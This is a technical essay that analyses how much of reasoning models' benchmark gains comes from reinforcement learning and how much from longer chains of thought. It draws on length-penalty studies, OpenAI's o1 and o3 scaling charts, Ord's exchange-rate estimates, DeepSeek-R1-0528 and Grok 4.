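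These results show that many tokens were nearly useless, but they don't show that RL raised accuracy without them. The paper's first version, from February 2025, reported slightly higher accuracy on AIME 2024 with 16% fewer tokens. The May version reports the same reduction in tokens, but with accuracy 3.3 points lower, which is one problem out of 30. Arora and Zanette also saw answers shorten with α at zero. They traced this to widely used training code that divides each answer's contribution by its length. Once they removed that bias, plain RL left the length unchanged.

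Other groups report gains. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) found that RL under a cap of 4,096 tokens shortened answers while accuracy mostly held or improved, and that adding a length penalty shortened them further. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, used only a cap to cut output by more than 70%, and exceeded the accuracy of the baselines they compared. They attribute earlier losses of accuracy to poorly tuned RL rather than to the length penalty. Outside mathematics, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reports that a length penalty improved both accuracy and efficiency on a yes-or-no task about stories.

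A more detailed before-and-after case comes from Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*. Their models choose among listed options and give a probability for each. The RL reward measures how much the reasoning improved those probabilities, and subtracts 0.0001 for each token beyond 3,072. For the 9-billion-parameter model:

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens of reasoning | 2,494 | 868 |
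| Reasoning that ended within the 4,096-token limit | 45.9% | 93.9% |
| Accuracy on held-out questions | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| DecisionPivot, pairs answered correctly | 53.3% | 59.9% |

DecisionPivot is a separate test made of pairs of cases that differ in one decisive detail, and a pair counts as correct only if the model gets both cases right. The gain of 6.6 points has an uncertainty interval of 5.0 to 8.3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The token counts come from the held-out questions, so the table doesn't show how much shorter the reasoning became on DecisionPivot.

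The gain came largely from the model learning to stop before it reached the token limit. Before RL, it hit the limit on 54% of the DecisionPivot questions, and its accuracy on those rose by 7.3 points. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points on questions where it had previously finished after 2,048 to 4,095 tokens, so some of the long reasoning had been useful.

In Zhuang and colleagues' runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell as the length limit in the reward tightened. The model scored 60.4% on DecisionPivot before RL. After RL, it scored 61.7% with no length penalty, 59.9% with a penalty beyond 3,072 tokens, and 52.9% with a penalty beyond 512 tokens.

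### The same training at different lengths

When a model is compared before and after RL, both its training and the length of its reasoning differ. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared RL runs with each other. They started from Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B-Base and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Only Qwen3-4B-Base was a plain base model. For each starting model, every run used the same problems, the same number of steps and a cap of 16,000 tokens. Only the method of controlling length and its strength varied.

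Accuracy usually rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the best run with a length penalty scored 24.7% at around 6,600 tokens, while the run without one scored 19.5% at over 12,000. The best run's penalty was heavier on problems the model often solved and lighter on hard ones.

Nohara and colleagues give no scores from before RL, but Ren and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B-Base on the same exam when they tested distillation. It scored 11.0% with about 3,800 tokens. The prompts and sampling differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that RL without a penalty more than tripled the length for a gain of 8.5 points, while RL with a penalty less than doubled it for a gain of 13.7. Most of the extra length in the first run therefore didn't improve the score. But even the penalised run produced longer chains than the base model, so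 it doesn't show that RL could have produced the gain without added length. The 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model in Kim and colleagues' experiments is better evidence for that, because it gained 12 points on MATH-500 from RL without noticeably longer answers.

The penalised run's 5.2-point lead probably overstates the typical benefit, because it is the gap between the best of several penalised runs, chosen by test score, and a single run without a penalty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the run without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised one. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics tests, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for the smaller and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the larger. The best length therefore depends on the problems, and for the hardest ones it may be longer than in any of the researchers' runs.

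Using the distilled model, Nohara and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the peak. Runs with short answers process fewer tokens per step, so they might have learned less, but the pattern remained when every run got the same computing time. Very long answers might have hit the token limit in the test, but doubling the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 changed little.

### Why longer chains stop helping

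To see what goes wrong at long lengths, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and grouped the identical ones. *Mode accuracy* is the share of problems for which the most common answer is right. *Mode leakage* is the average share of answers that differ from the most common one. Here is an invented case with two problems and ten answers to each:

| | Model with short chains | Model with long chains |
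|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 9 right, 1 wrong | 6 right, 4 different wrong answers |
| Problem 2 | 4 right, 6 with the same wrong answer | 6 right, 4 different wrong answers |
| pass@1 | 65% | 60% |
| Mode accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Mode leakage | 25% | 40% |

The model with long chains does worse if we draw one answer but much better if we take a vote. Nohara and colleagues found a milder version of this. The accuracy of the models' most common answer (mode accuracy) generally kept rising with length, even where pass@1 had levelled off or begun to fall. Leakage rose at the long end, as individual answers scattered more. In three of the four cases the paper examines most closely, leakage was also high at very short lengths, where no one answer dominated.

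Whether the longest chains help therefore depends on how we score them. A majority vote could recover the hidden gain, but it multiplies the compute spent on chains that are already long. These measures don't explain why the answers vary. A longer chain may give a model more chances to abandon a correct answer, as happened when Tarunokusumo and Cunha forced a small model to keep thinking.

### Long chains during training

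A length cap can apply during training, testing, or both, and the two caps may have different effects. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with RL on polynomial equations, using training caps from 128 to 4,096 tokens. They then tested each version on new polynomial problems and on mixed arithmetic, which was not part of the RL training. Scores are pass@10, averaged over three training runs.

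Accuracy on the polynomials stopped improving at a training cap of 256 tokens and fell slightly at higher caps, while accuracy on the arithmetic kept rising up to a cap of 4,096. Both patterns held when every model had the same 4,096-token cap at test time, so the models trained under tight caps were not failing because they ran out of tokens during the test. A developer who looked only at the polynomials would have concluded that a training cap of 256 tokens was enough.

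The models trained under tight caps learned to answer with little working. Under caps of 128 and 256 tokens, the reward stayed near zero at first and began to rise just as answers suddenly became shorter. One test problem asked for the smallest root of 5x³ + 13x² + 4x − 4. The model trained under 128 tokens gave only the final answer. The one trained under 256 listed three roots, two of them wrong, but still gave the right final answer. The one trained under 4,096 tried candidates one by one, found −2, divided it out and solved the rest. All three answers earn the same reward if only the final answer is checked, but only the last method is likely to carry over to other problems.

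Training with long chains therefore gave a benefit that remained when all models had the same length cap at test time. This does not establish a benefit at equal length, because the models trained under tight caps kept writing short answers even when they had room for long ones. The arithmetic gain could come from better habits, the extra tokens those habits use, or both.

This also complicates the accuracy surface, which describes RL by a single amount r. Xue's runs used the same data, reward and number of steps, but the models differed in ability because the cap differed. A matched-length comparison equalizes tokens only at test time, so everything a model learned from long chains during training would count as a gain from RL. Part of the measured effect of RL can therefore be an effect of chain length during training.

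### Sharpening or discovery

In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University argue that RL mostly *sharpens* the base model when responses are limited to fewer than 8,192 tokens, the training data is narrow and the reward is 0 or 1. In other words, it makes solutions the model can already find more likely, as Yue and colleagues also concluded. Each rewarded success comes up more often in the next round, so answers become shorter and more alike. With enough tokens, Setlur and Kumar argue, RL can instead produce what they call *discovery* by rewarding chains that combine solving, checking and revising, which the base model would rarely write at such length.

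Xue's results fit the first half of the argument well. With caps of 128 and 256 tokens, the models converged on short answers that worked for one kind of problem. But accuracy on the unfamiliar problems was still rising at a cap of 4,096 tokens, half of Setlur and Kumar's threshold. Whether a limit is tight must depend on the problems, and 4,096 tokens is generous for a cubic equation.

Nohara's results fit too, though less directly. Sharpening should make answers more consistent, and the penalised runs near the peak did have lower leakage than the longest runs. The longest runs had better mode accuracy, but that doesn't prove discovery, because a right answer that was second most common can become the most common. Deciding between sharpening and discovery would take a comparison with the base model over many attempts, like Yue's.

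In Setlur and Kumar's earlier work, models trained with RL that rewarded only final answers rarely solved hard problems that the starting model had missed in 256 attempts. Models trained with RL that also rewarded progress along the way solved many of them. Whether a model discovers anything can therefore depend on the kind of reward, and a high cap on length alone may not be enough.

If Setlur and Kumar are right, how well we can separate the gains from RL and from longer reasoning depends on which kind of gain RL produces. A sharpened model does better even at the base model's own length, so its gain appears when lengths are matched. A model that has learned to check and revise needs tokens to do so, and most of its gain will appear only when it has them, so the interaction between RL and length is largest in this case.

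### When length's share is negative

The usual way of splitting a gain breaks down in an odd way when RL raises accuracy and cuts tokens. Suppose a model scores 40% at 4,000 tokens before RL. After RL, its accuracy-token curve runs through 50% at 1,500 tokens, 57% at 4,000 and 65% at 12,000. These figures are invented, but the slope of about 5 points per doubling is close to Ord's for Claude 3.7 on MATH level 5. The matched-length gain is 17 points. The shares depend on the length at which the developer runs the finished model:

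| Tokens after RL | Score | Total gain | RL's share | Length's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 65% | 25 points | 68% | 32% |
| 4,000 | 57% | 17 points | 100% | 0% |
| 1,500 | 50% | 10 points | 170% | −70% |

RL added 17 points and the developer gave up 7 of them for shorter answers, so the net gain was 10 points and RL's share of it was 170%. Percentages work well when all the causes change the score in the same direction. Here a loss partly cancels a gain, so it is clearer to report +17 and −7. The RL-trained model is the same in all three rows, so RL's share can move from 68% to 170% without any change in what RL did. Comparisons of commercial models have the same problem whenever a newer model scores higher with fewer tokens.

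The order of the steps still matters. If the model before RL would score 25% at 1,500 tokens, then shortening the chains first lowers the score by 15 points and RL raises it by 25. Of the net gain of 10 points, shortening then accounts for −150% and RL for 250%.

Shares of the net change also become useless when that change is small. Without forcing, Tarunokusumo and Cunha's RL-trained model scored 2 points below the imitation-only model it started from, but it scored 33 points higher when both used about 650 tokens. Shortening therefore lowered the score by 35 points and RL raised it by 33, for a net change of −2. Dividing by −2 gives length a share of 1,750% and RL a share of −1,650%, although the two effects are almost equal in size. The main gain was an eightfold cut in tokens at nearly the same accuracy.

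Length's share of the gain can be positive even when RL shortens the chain of thought. If the RL-trained model scored only 46% at 4,000 tokens, because further reasoning led it to abandon right answers, then cutting its reasoning to 1,500 tokens would have added 4 of the 10 points. Nohara's falling curves show that training for shorter chains can produce a better model. They don't show whether any one of those models would do worse with more tokens, because each point is a separately trained model. Testing that would require varying the length while keeping the model's parameters fixed.

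## OpenAI's charts from o1 to GPT-5: slopes and shifts of the curve

When OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, it published a chart that seemed to separate the effects of training from those of longer reasoning. The chart, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), plots o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME problems against RL training compute in the left panel and against the compute the model uses to think about a problem in the right. Accuracy climbs fairly steadily in both panels. The compute axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI left the numbers off them.

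If the left panel varies only RL training (r) and the right panel varies only thinking time (t), the chart shows both slopes of the accuracy surface A(r, t). Comparing the slopes then shows how much extra thinking time would raise accuracy as much as a given increase in RL training.

### An exchange rate from two slopes

Ord worked out that rate in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, an Oxford preprint of an essay he first posted in October 2025. Both horizontal axes span a factor of about 100, as confirmed by a labelled version of the chart that OpenAI released in 2025. Over that range, more RL raises accuracy from about 33% to 66%, and more thinking raises it from about 20% to 80%. The RL line is therefore roughly half as steep, and because the axes are logarithmic, the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten. Ord thus estimates that going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times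 the thinking or 10,000 times the RL.

A chart from the April 2025 launch of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, extends the RL line. It covers a thousandfold increase in RL compute for o1 and a further tenfold increase for o3, over which accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88%. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the 16.5 points on the o1 chart. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues against reading the axis as total training compute, because OpenAI would then have had to train many versions of o1 with most of their pre-training missing, and such models would be unlikely to score 25% on AIME.

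The figure of 10,000 is a round number. Fitting a straight line to Ord's readings gives about 4,300 for the o1 chart and 7,400 for the o3 chart. Fitting an S-shaped curve gives about 11,000 for o1 and 4,500 for o3. All four estimates are far above 100.

RL improved models with little extra compute at first because it started small. If the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 took total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, it raised the total by about 9% and improved the model as much as tripling the tokens in every answer would have. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. From the rate at which RL improves models, Ord estimates that RL would need a million times more compute to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next. That estimate also depends on a rough conversion between training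 and inference compute, so it is much less certain than the slopes.

### What the two panels hold fixed

The exchange rate assumes that the left panel measures the effect of RL alone, which requires the model to think for the same length at every stage of training. OpenAI doesn't give the thinking length in the left panel or say which stage of training produced the model in the right one. It says only that, for its other results, it ran o1 at the "maximal test-time compute setting" unless it specified otherwise. Even if the chart used that setting too, the thinking length could still have changed, because the model can learn to think for longer as it trains.

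The left line ends at about 66% and the right line at about 80%, but they should end at the same height if both finish with the fully trained model at its maximal setting. Perhaps OpenAI used less thinking in the left panel; on the right line, 66% corresponds to about a third of the maximum compute. Or perhaps it used a later, better model in the right panel. OpenAI's results table gives o1 74.4% on AIME 2024, which matches neither end. Ord's readings are approximate, and the panels may use different AIME problems, so we can't tell from the mismatch which explanation is right.

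### Total and partial slopes

Suppose that o1's chains of thought got longer during training, as R1-Zero's did. The slope of the left panel then has two parts:

dA/dlog r = ∂A/∂log r + (∂A/∂log t) × (dlog t/dlog r)

The left-hand side is the *total slope*, the gain per tenfold increase in RL when the chains are allowed to lengthen. The term ∂A/∂log r is the *partial slope*, the gain from the same increase with length held fixed. The final product is the gain from added length, calculated as the slope of the accuracy-token curve times the rate at which RL lengthens the chains. Logarithms are base 10, so A's slopes are in percentage points per tenfold increase.

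Ord's readings supply two of these numbers. The total slope is 16.5 points, and the accuracy-token curve rises 30 points per tenfold increase in thinking. OpenAI hasn't published how fast o1's chains grew, so the growth rate has to be an assumption. If they doubled with each tenfold increase in RL, dlog t/dlog r is log 2, or about 0.30. Longer chains then account for 30 × 0.30 = 9 points, and RL at a fixed length for the other 7.5. More than half of the rise in the panel that is supposed to show RL would come from length. Other growth rates give very different splits:

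| Growth in chain length per tenfold RL | Gain from added length | Gain from RL at fixed length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 16.5 points |
| 1.5 times | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| 2 times | 9.0 points | 7.5 points |
| 3.2 times | 15.0 points | 1.5 points |

At about 3.5 times, RL at a fixed length would contribute nothing.

R1-Zero shows that the last row is plausible. In the comments on *How Well Does RL Scale* (2025), a forum copy of the essay, Ord points out that R1-Zero's responses grew almost linearly, from 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. Each step takes more compute as the responses get longer, so total compute grows roughly as the square of the number of steps, and length grows as the square root of compute. A tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies length by about 3.2.

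But the calculation applies R1-Zero's growth rate to the slopes of o1, a different company's model. It also assumes that a tenfold increase in thinking raised the score by 30 points at every stage of training. The right panel shows only one model, possibly the finished one, and earlier versions may have gained less from extra tokens. If so, length contributed less near the start of the run than the table suggests.

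Longer chains also affect the horizontal axis. If length grows as it did in R1-Zero, 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many training steps. Ord concludes that this could explain part of RL's shallow slope. With that growth in length, 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute would be 33 points per tenfold increase in steps, so the slope for the same run depends on whether r stands for compute or steps. A commenter suggested controlling the length of attempts during training. Arora and Zanette, among others, did this with length penalties, though mainly to reduce the compute used per answer.

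The difference between total and partial slopes also affects Ord's estimate, in the same discussion, that RL would contribute about 20% of future gains from scaling RL and inference compute, with "token-use fixed". He reasoned that a developer would sensibly scale RL by half as many factors of ten as inference, and that each factor of RL would be worth half as much, so the gains would be in a ratio of 1 to 4. But the value of each RL factor comes from the left panel, so it holds token use fixed only if the chains there didn't grow. If they doubled with each tenfold increase in RL, the same calculation with 7.5 points in place of 16.5 gives RL a share of 11%.

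### How a new model's curve can differ from the old one

Developers rarely publish training curves, but they often publish accuracy at several effort settings for a new model and its predecessor. These charts avoid the problem with the left panel because they show both models' accuracy at known amounts of thinking.

The new curve may be *shifted*, so that it lies above the old one by the same amount everywhere. It may be *steeper*, so that each extra token helps more. Or it may be *extended*, following the old curve up to the length where the old model stopped improving and then continuing to rise. In this invented example, the old model gains 30 points from a tenfold increase in tokens and nothing after 10,000:

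| | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | Tokens needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 50% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Shifted | 35% | 65% | 65% | 3,200 |
| Steeper | 20% | 65% | 65% | 4,600 |
| Extended | 20% | 50% | 80% | 10,000 |

We can describe the shifted model's lead as 15 points at the same length or as a 3.2-fold saving in tokens at the same score. For parallel straight lines with a slope of b points per tenfold increase in tokens, a lead of d points equals a token multiple of 10^(d/b), here 10^(15/30). When the curve bends, a given lead no longer equals a fixed token multiple. Near a ceiling, the old model gains so little from each extra token that it may need many times more tokens to make up a single point. The old model never reaches 60% in the table, so we can't give a multiple for that score.

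Neither number is constant for the steeper model. Its lead grows from zero at 1,000 tokens to 15 points at 10,000, so a chart that reports a single lead reflects an unstated choice of length.

A commenter on Ord's essay argued that RL's main benefit is to raise the level at which extra thinking stops helping, because GPT-5 is far better than GPT-4 when both use a great deal of inference. The commenter asked whether xAI could match Grok 4 by giving its purely pre-trained version 100 times the inference, since the finished model had probably had at least 10,000 times the RL. Ord replied that most of RL's benefit comes from enabling longer thinking, so RL doesn't spare developers the rising cost of each answer.

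The gain from one model to another at the same reasoning length can be measured only at lengths where both have scores. If the old model ran from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens and the new one from 5,000 to 100,000, the comparison covers 5,000 to 10,000. Comparing them at any other length requires extending a line past the data, as Ord did to estimate Claude 3.7's score at Claude 3.5's length.

Whether the gain can be split in only one way also depends on how the curve changes. If it shifts in parallel, A(r, t) is the sum of a term for RL and a term for length, with no interaction between them. If it becomes steeper or extends further, RL and length interact, so the split depends on which is counted first.

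### From o1 to o3 to GPT-5

Ord estimates that ten times as much RL training improves a model about as much as letting it use three times as many tokens. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL training as o1, so he predicted that o1 would need about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. He measured a gap of roughly that size in OpenAI's comparison of the two models at several amounts of thinking.

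Because this comparison is at equal tokens, it also helps interpret the left panel. On a line that rises 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens, a threefold saving in tokens is equivalent to about 14 points, nearly all of the left panel's 16.5. If o1's chains had doubled with each tenfold increase in RL, the gain at fixed length would have been only 7.5 points, equivalent to a saving of about 1.8 times. So either o1's chains barely lengthened in the left panel, perhaps because OpenAI tested every stage at the same length, or something other than the amount of RL accounts for the remaining factor of 1.7. Both are plausible, since a new generation usually brings other improvements, such as a better base model or better training data, which would also shift the curve. The slope on OpenAI's comparison chart may also not be 30 points.

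Ord finds a similar shift for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. On GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. This is weaker evidence for his exchange rate, because OpenAI hasn't published how much RL training GPT-5 had. Ord writes that the shift "would fit" another tenfold increase in RL. But if we infer the amount of RL from the shift, we can't also use the shift to confirm the rate.

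If o3's curve is o1's curve shifted sideways, the gain from o1 to o3 over the lengths that both models cover can be divided between reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The gain from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 could not be divided this way, because nobody knew how well the older model would use long chains. Perhaps reinforcement learning and reasoning length interact strongly when a model first learns to use long chains and only weakly once it can. A threefold gap between two lines on a published chart is weak evidence for this, since we would also need to know that the slopes are equal.

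### The same score with fewer tokens

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a later comparison on FrontierMath, Epoch's own collection of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, scored roughly 27% at high effort and used about 43 million output tokens. Eight months later, in December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million, or 8.6 times fewer.

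Cost fell only about threefold, since each GPT-5.2 token cost roughly three times as much. Equal token counts therefore don't mean equal computation. A larger model can do more work per token, which appears as an improvement at fixed length when models are compared at equal token counts.

The comparison also uses a single score, with the two models at opposite ends of their effort ranges. If o4-mini's curve had flattened by high effort, a lower setting might have reached 25% with half the tokens, and the saving at that score would look much smaller. The two FrontierMath figures don't show how far apart the models' scores would be at equal tokens.

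Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, did a version of this comparison in dollars with many more models. They combined token prices from April 2024 to October 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a test, and fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) straightens an S-shaped curve into a line. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly leftward shift of the curve, measured in money. They found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year for models that were not both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. After allowing for cheaper hardware, and using only open models to limit the effect of competition on prices, they estimated that better algorithms accounted for about a threefold fall each year.

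This equation assumes that the curve moves by the same factor at every score. When Gundlach and colleagues dropped that assumption and grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. The curves are therefore not moving in parallel, at least when measured in money, and a single figure for the yearly saving leaves out most of the pattern. Meanwhile, the cost of running the tests stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and think for longer. A given score did become cheaper to reach, but developers and users have largely spent the saving on higher scores.

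### How reliable is the RL slope?

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that extra inference often looks like the cheaper way to solve problems a model can already solve with enough thinking. But it doubts his figure of 10,000, because the o1 chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axes, and outsiders can't see the details that affect such slopes. The chart in Ord's preprint does have numbers on its axes. But his RL slopes still come from one company and from versions of one exam, and he knows of no RL training curves from OpenAI for other tests.

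Epoch also objects that a better algorithm can change the slope. It cites ScaleRL, a training recipe whose slope on comparable tests was more than twice that of GRPO, the method behind R1-Zero. If o1's total slope doubled from 16.5 to 33 points, going from 20% to 80% would take about 66 times as much RL, less than the 100 times as much thinking needed for the same gain. Epoch points out that the ScaleRL runs used much less compute than o1 or o3, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI could have doubled its slope. It also suspects that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient early on, when RL was a small part of the training cost, and that algorithms have improved since.

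ScaleRL comes from Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They describe a training run by

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after compute C, R₀ is the share at the start, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to medium-sized runs, combined the best choices into one recipe, and checked the predictions by continuing training up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

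A curve like this has no single slope. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 80% and has B = 1. Going from a tenth of C_mid to ten times C_mid raises its score from about 25% to 75%, or nearly 25 points per tenfold increase. The next tenfold increase adds only about 5 points. Ord treats the o1 line as the central part of a larger S-curve, and the o3 chart covers four factors of ten, which makes this more convincing. But the slope in the middle is a poor guide to the gain from the next tenfold increase.

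The training recipe can change the ceiling as well as the slope. Letting the model generate new attempts while the trainer updates it raised B and left R_max about the same. Dropping problems that all attempts solved or all attempts failed raised R_max. In one sensitive method, raising a clip setting from 0.26 to 0.27 lowered the fitted ceiling from 0.530 to 0.480. These results support Epoch's view that a slope from one company's chart can't represent RL in general. However, Khatri and colleagues used one set of math problems and mostly one 8-billion-parameter model. As with OpenAI's left panel, their R(C) also includes whatever the model gains by writing more, unless the chains stay the same length.

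Epoch also notes, in Ord's favour, that he mostly measures extra inference as longer thinking by one model and leaves out methods such as sampling many answers and keeping the best. Counting those methods could make the returns to inference higher than he estimates.

Epoch thanks Ord for comments on its article, but his writing from the same month is about how much RL growth remains, not about the slope. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he estimated that RL compute could grow about tenfold before matching pre-training compute, and that enough compute was available for another tenfold increase after that. He was slightly more optimistic than in his October essay, which allowed for one more tenfold increase. He expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027, not in 2026.

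### Curves for longer tasks

Comparing models at equal tokens gets harder when newer models attempt larger tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026) separates two reasons a model's token use might grow. The model may be taking on tasks that would take a person longer, or it may be using more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. A model that uses ten times the tokens on a task ten times as long uses the same number of tokens per unit of work.

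Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, illustrates this with invented data, plotting a model's *time horizon* against its budget. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. At first the horizon grows in proportion to the budget, as it would for a human worker, and then the curve flattens. A better model moves the curve slightly to the left and, above all, keeps it proportional up to larger budgets. He suspects that most progress during 2025 looked like this. The change is an extension, but he wouldn't credit it to inference scaling, because the cost relative to a human's stays the same. He acknowledges that some advances came from using much more compute relative to human cost, probably including those behind the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

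Replying to Greenblatt, Ord turned to curves based on data from METR, an organisation that measures time horizons. The earliest model, o1-preview, was worse at every cost, but the curves for OpenAI's other models cross, so a newer model is cheaper for tasks of some lengths and more expensive for others. Ord had expected a model with more RL, such as o3 compared with o1, to do better at every cost. If the curves are right, o3's threefold saving over o1 doesn't carry over to long tasks, and the size and direction of the gain depend on where on the curves we compare the models.

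Greenblatt answered that these curves understate what the models can do on small budgets, because they show how far a model had got when it was cut off early, as a hard cap cuts off a chain of thought. A model that leaves an essential part of the job until its budget is nearly gone will score very badly at half the budget. He gave GPT-5 as an example, which might have worked differently if it had been told its budget was smaller. Ord accepted the point. A fair test of successive models would tell each one its budget at the start and measure the best it can do within that budget, but in February 2026 Greenblatt said only that METR might run such a test at some point.

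## Updated models on the same base: DeepSeek-R1-0528, Grok 4 and hidden changes

When we compare Claude 3.5 with Claude 3.7, or o1 with o3, we don't know whether the newer model started from the same base. We do know this for DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528, an update released in May 2025. According to Zhitong Finance's *Deepseek-R1-0528 Update Official Detailed Explanation* (2025), the update still uses V3-Base, the base model from December 2024, but DeepSeek used more computing power for post-training, the stages of training that follow text prediction. ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, also reports that only the post-training changed.

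### More post-training on one base

According to DeepSeek's model card on Hugging Face's *DeepSeek R1 0528* page, R1 scored 70.0% on AIME 2025 and R1-0528 scored 87.5%. The average number of tokens per question rose from 12,000 to 23,000. The cap was 64,000 tokens, and each score averages 16 answers per question.

The card attributes the gain to "enhanced thinking depth". If that just means longer chains, each extra token would have to be unusually valuable. Going from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens is 0.94 doublings, so a gain of 17.5 points would require 18.6 points per doubling, about twice the slope of OpenAI's o1 chart. Other slopes give other splits:

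| Assumed gain per doubling of tokens | Longer chains | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 points (Claude 3.7 on MATH level 5) | 5.4 points | 12.1 points |
| 9.0 points (o1 on AIME) | 8.5 points | 9.0 points |
| 18.6 points (needed for length to explain it all) | 17.5 points | 0 points |

These slopes come from other companies' models, and a straight line probably overstates the value of length so close to 100%. If we instead fit an S-shaped curve to the o1 readings and assume R1-0528's curve is equally steep, R1-0528 would score about 82.5% at 12,000 tokens. Longer chains would then account for 5 points and everything else for 12.5.

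Measuring R1-0528's score at an average of 12,000 tokens could replace these assumptions. The card doesn't include that score, but both models are open, so anyone with the hardware could estimate it by capping R1-0528's thinking. The estimate would probably be too low because R1-0528 didn't learn to work under that cap. Making R1 think for 23,000 tokens, perhaps by adding "Wait", would give the split in the other order, with the gain from longer reasoning measured before the gain from training.

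Even with both measurements, we wouldn't know how much of "everything else" came from more RL. In the model card, DeepSeek mentions "increased computational resources" and "algorithmic optimization" without giving amounts, and NVIDIA, which hosts a copy of the model, lists the training data as undisclosed. The gain could come from a longer run, a better algorithm or better problems. We also don't know whether DeepSeek continued training R1 or started again from V3-Base.

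The model card gives token counts only for AIME, so we can't try to separate the two kinds of gain on the other tests. R1-0528 gained 9.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 9.8 on LiveCodeBench, but lost 2.3 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. These results fit an update that improved the model's reasoning without adding to its knowledge.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, after a far larger increase in RL. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes running RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. According to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025), Grok 4's RL used as much compute as its pre-training.

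If both models had the same amount of pre-training compute, P, Grok 3 would have taken 1.1P in total and Grok 4 would have taken 2P, so a tenfold increase in RL compute would have raised total compute by a factor of only 1.8. "Equal compute" could also mean equal GPU time rather than equal arithmetic. The two differ because during RL a model writes its attempts one token at a time, which tends to leave part of each chip's capacity idle.

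It isn't clear whether Grok 3 and Grok 4 share a pre-trained model. xAI presents Grok 3 as the step that scaled up pre-training and Grok 4 as the step that scaled up RL, which fits a shared base but doesn't establish one. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. This estimate can't show whether the base is shared, because Epoch started from what it knew about Grok 3 and scaled it up using xAI's statements, which it calls "often vague".

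Even if the base is the same, the amount of RL isn't the only difference. xAI says it also made its training six times more compute-efficient. If that came on top of the tenfold increase in compute, the effective increase was sixtyfold, or about 1.8 factors of ten instead of one. Any gain per factor of ten would be little more than half as large as it first appears.

xAI's post also has a chart of accuracy during training on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. It plots pass@1 against compute and labels three conditions: without tools, with tools, and "TTC", which presumably stands for test-time compute. The chart therefore combines training, tools and extra inference. If Grok's chains also grew during training, its training curve has the same problem as the left panel of OpenAI's o1 chart.

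Outsiders can't easily test this. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Grok 4* that users can't see the model's reasoning tokens or turn reasoning off. By contrast, Epoch could run Claude 3.7 without extended thinking.

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* reports that Grok 4 scored 88% across several mathematics competitions combined, against 85% for the previous best models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. This three-point lead does not show that ten times the RL had little effect, because it compares Grok 4 with rivals rather than with Grok 3, and all three models are near the top of the scale.

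### Base models that change, and bases that have already learned from RL

OpenAI has not said which pre-trained model o3 started from. It released o3 in April 2025, the same week as GPT-4.1, so o3 could have started from the older GPT-4o or from something newer. If the base was newer and better, Ord's comparison overstates the effect of RL, because part of the token saving he credits to o3's extra RL came from pre-training.

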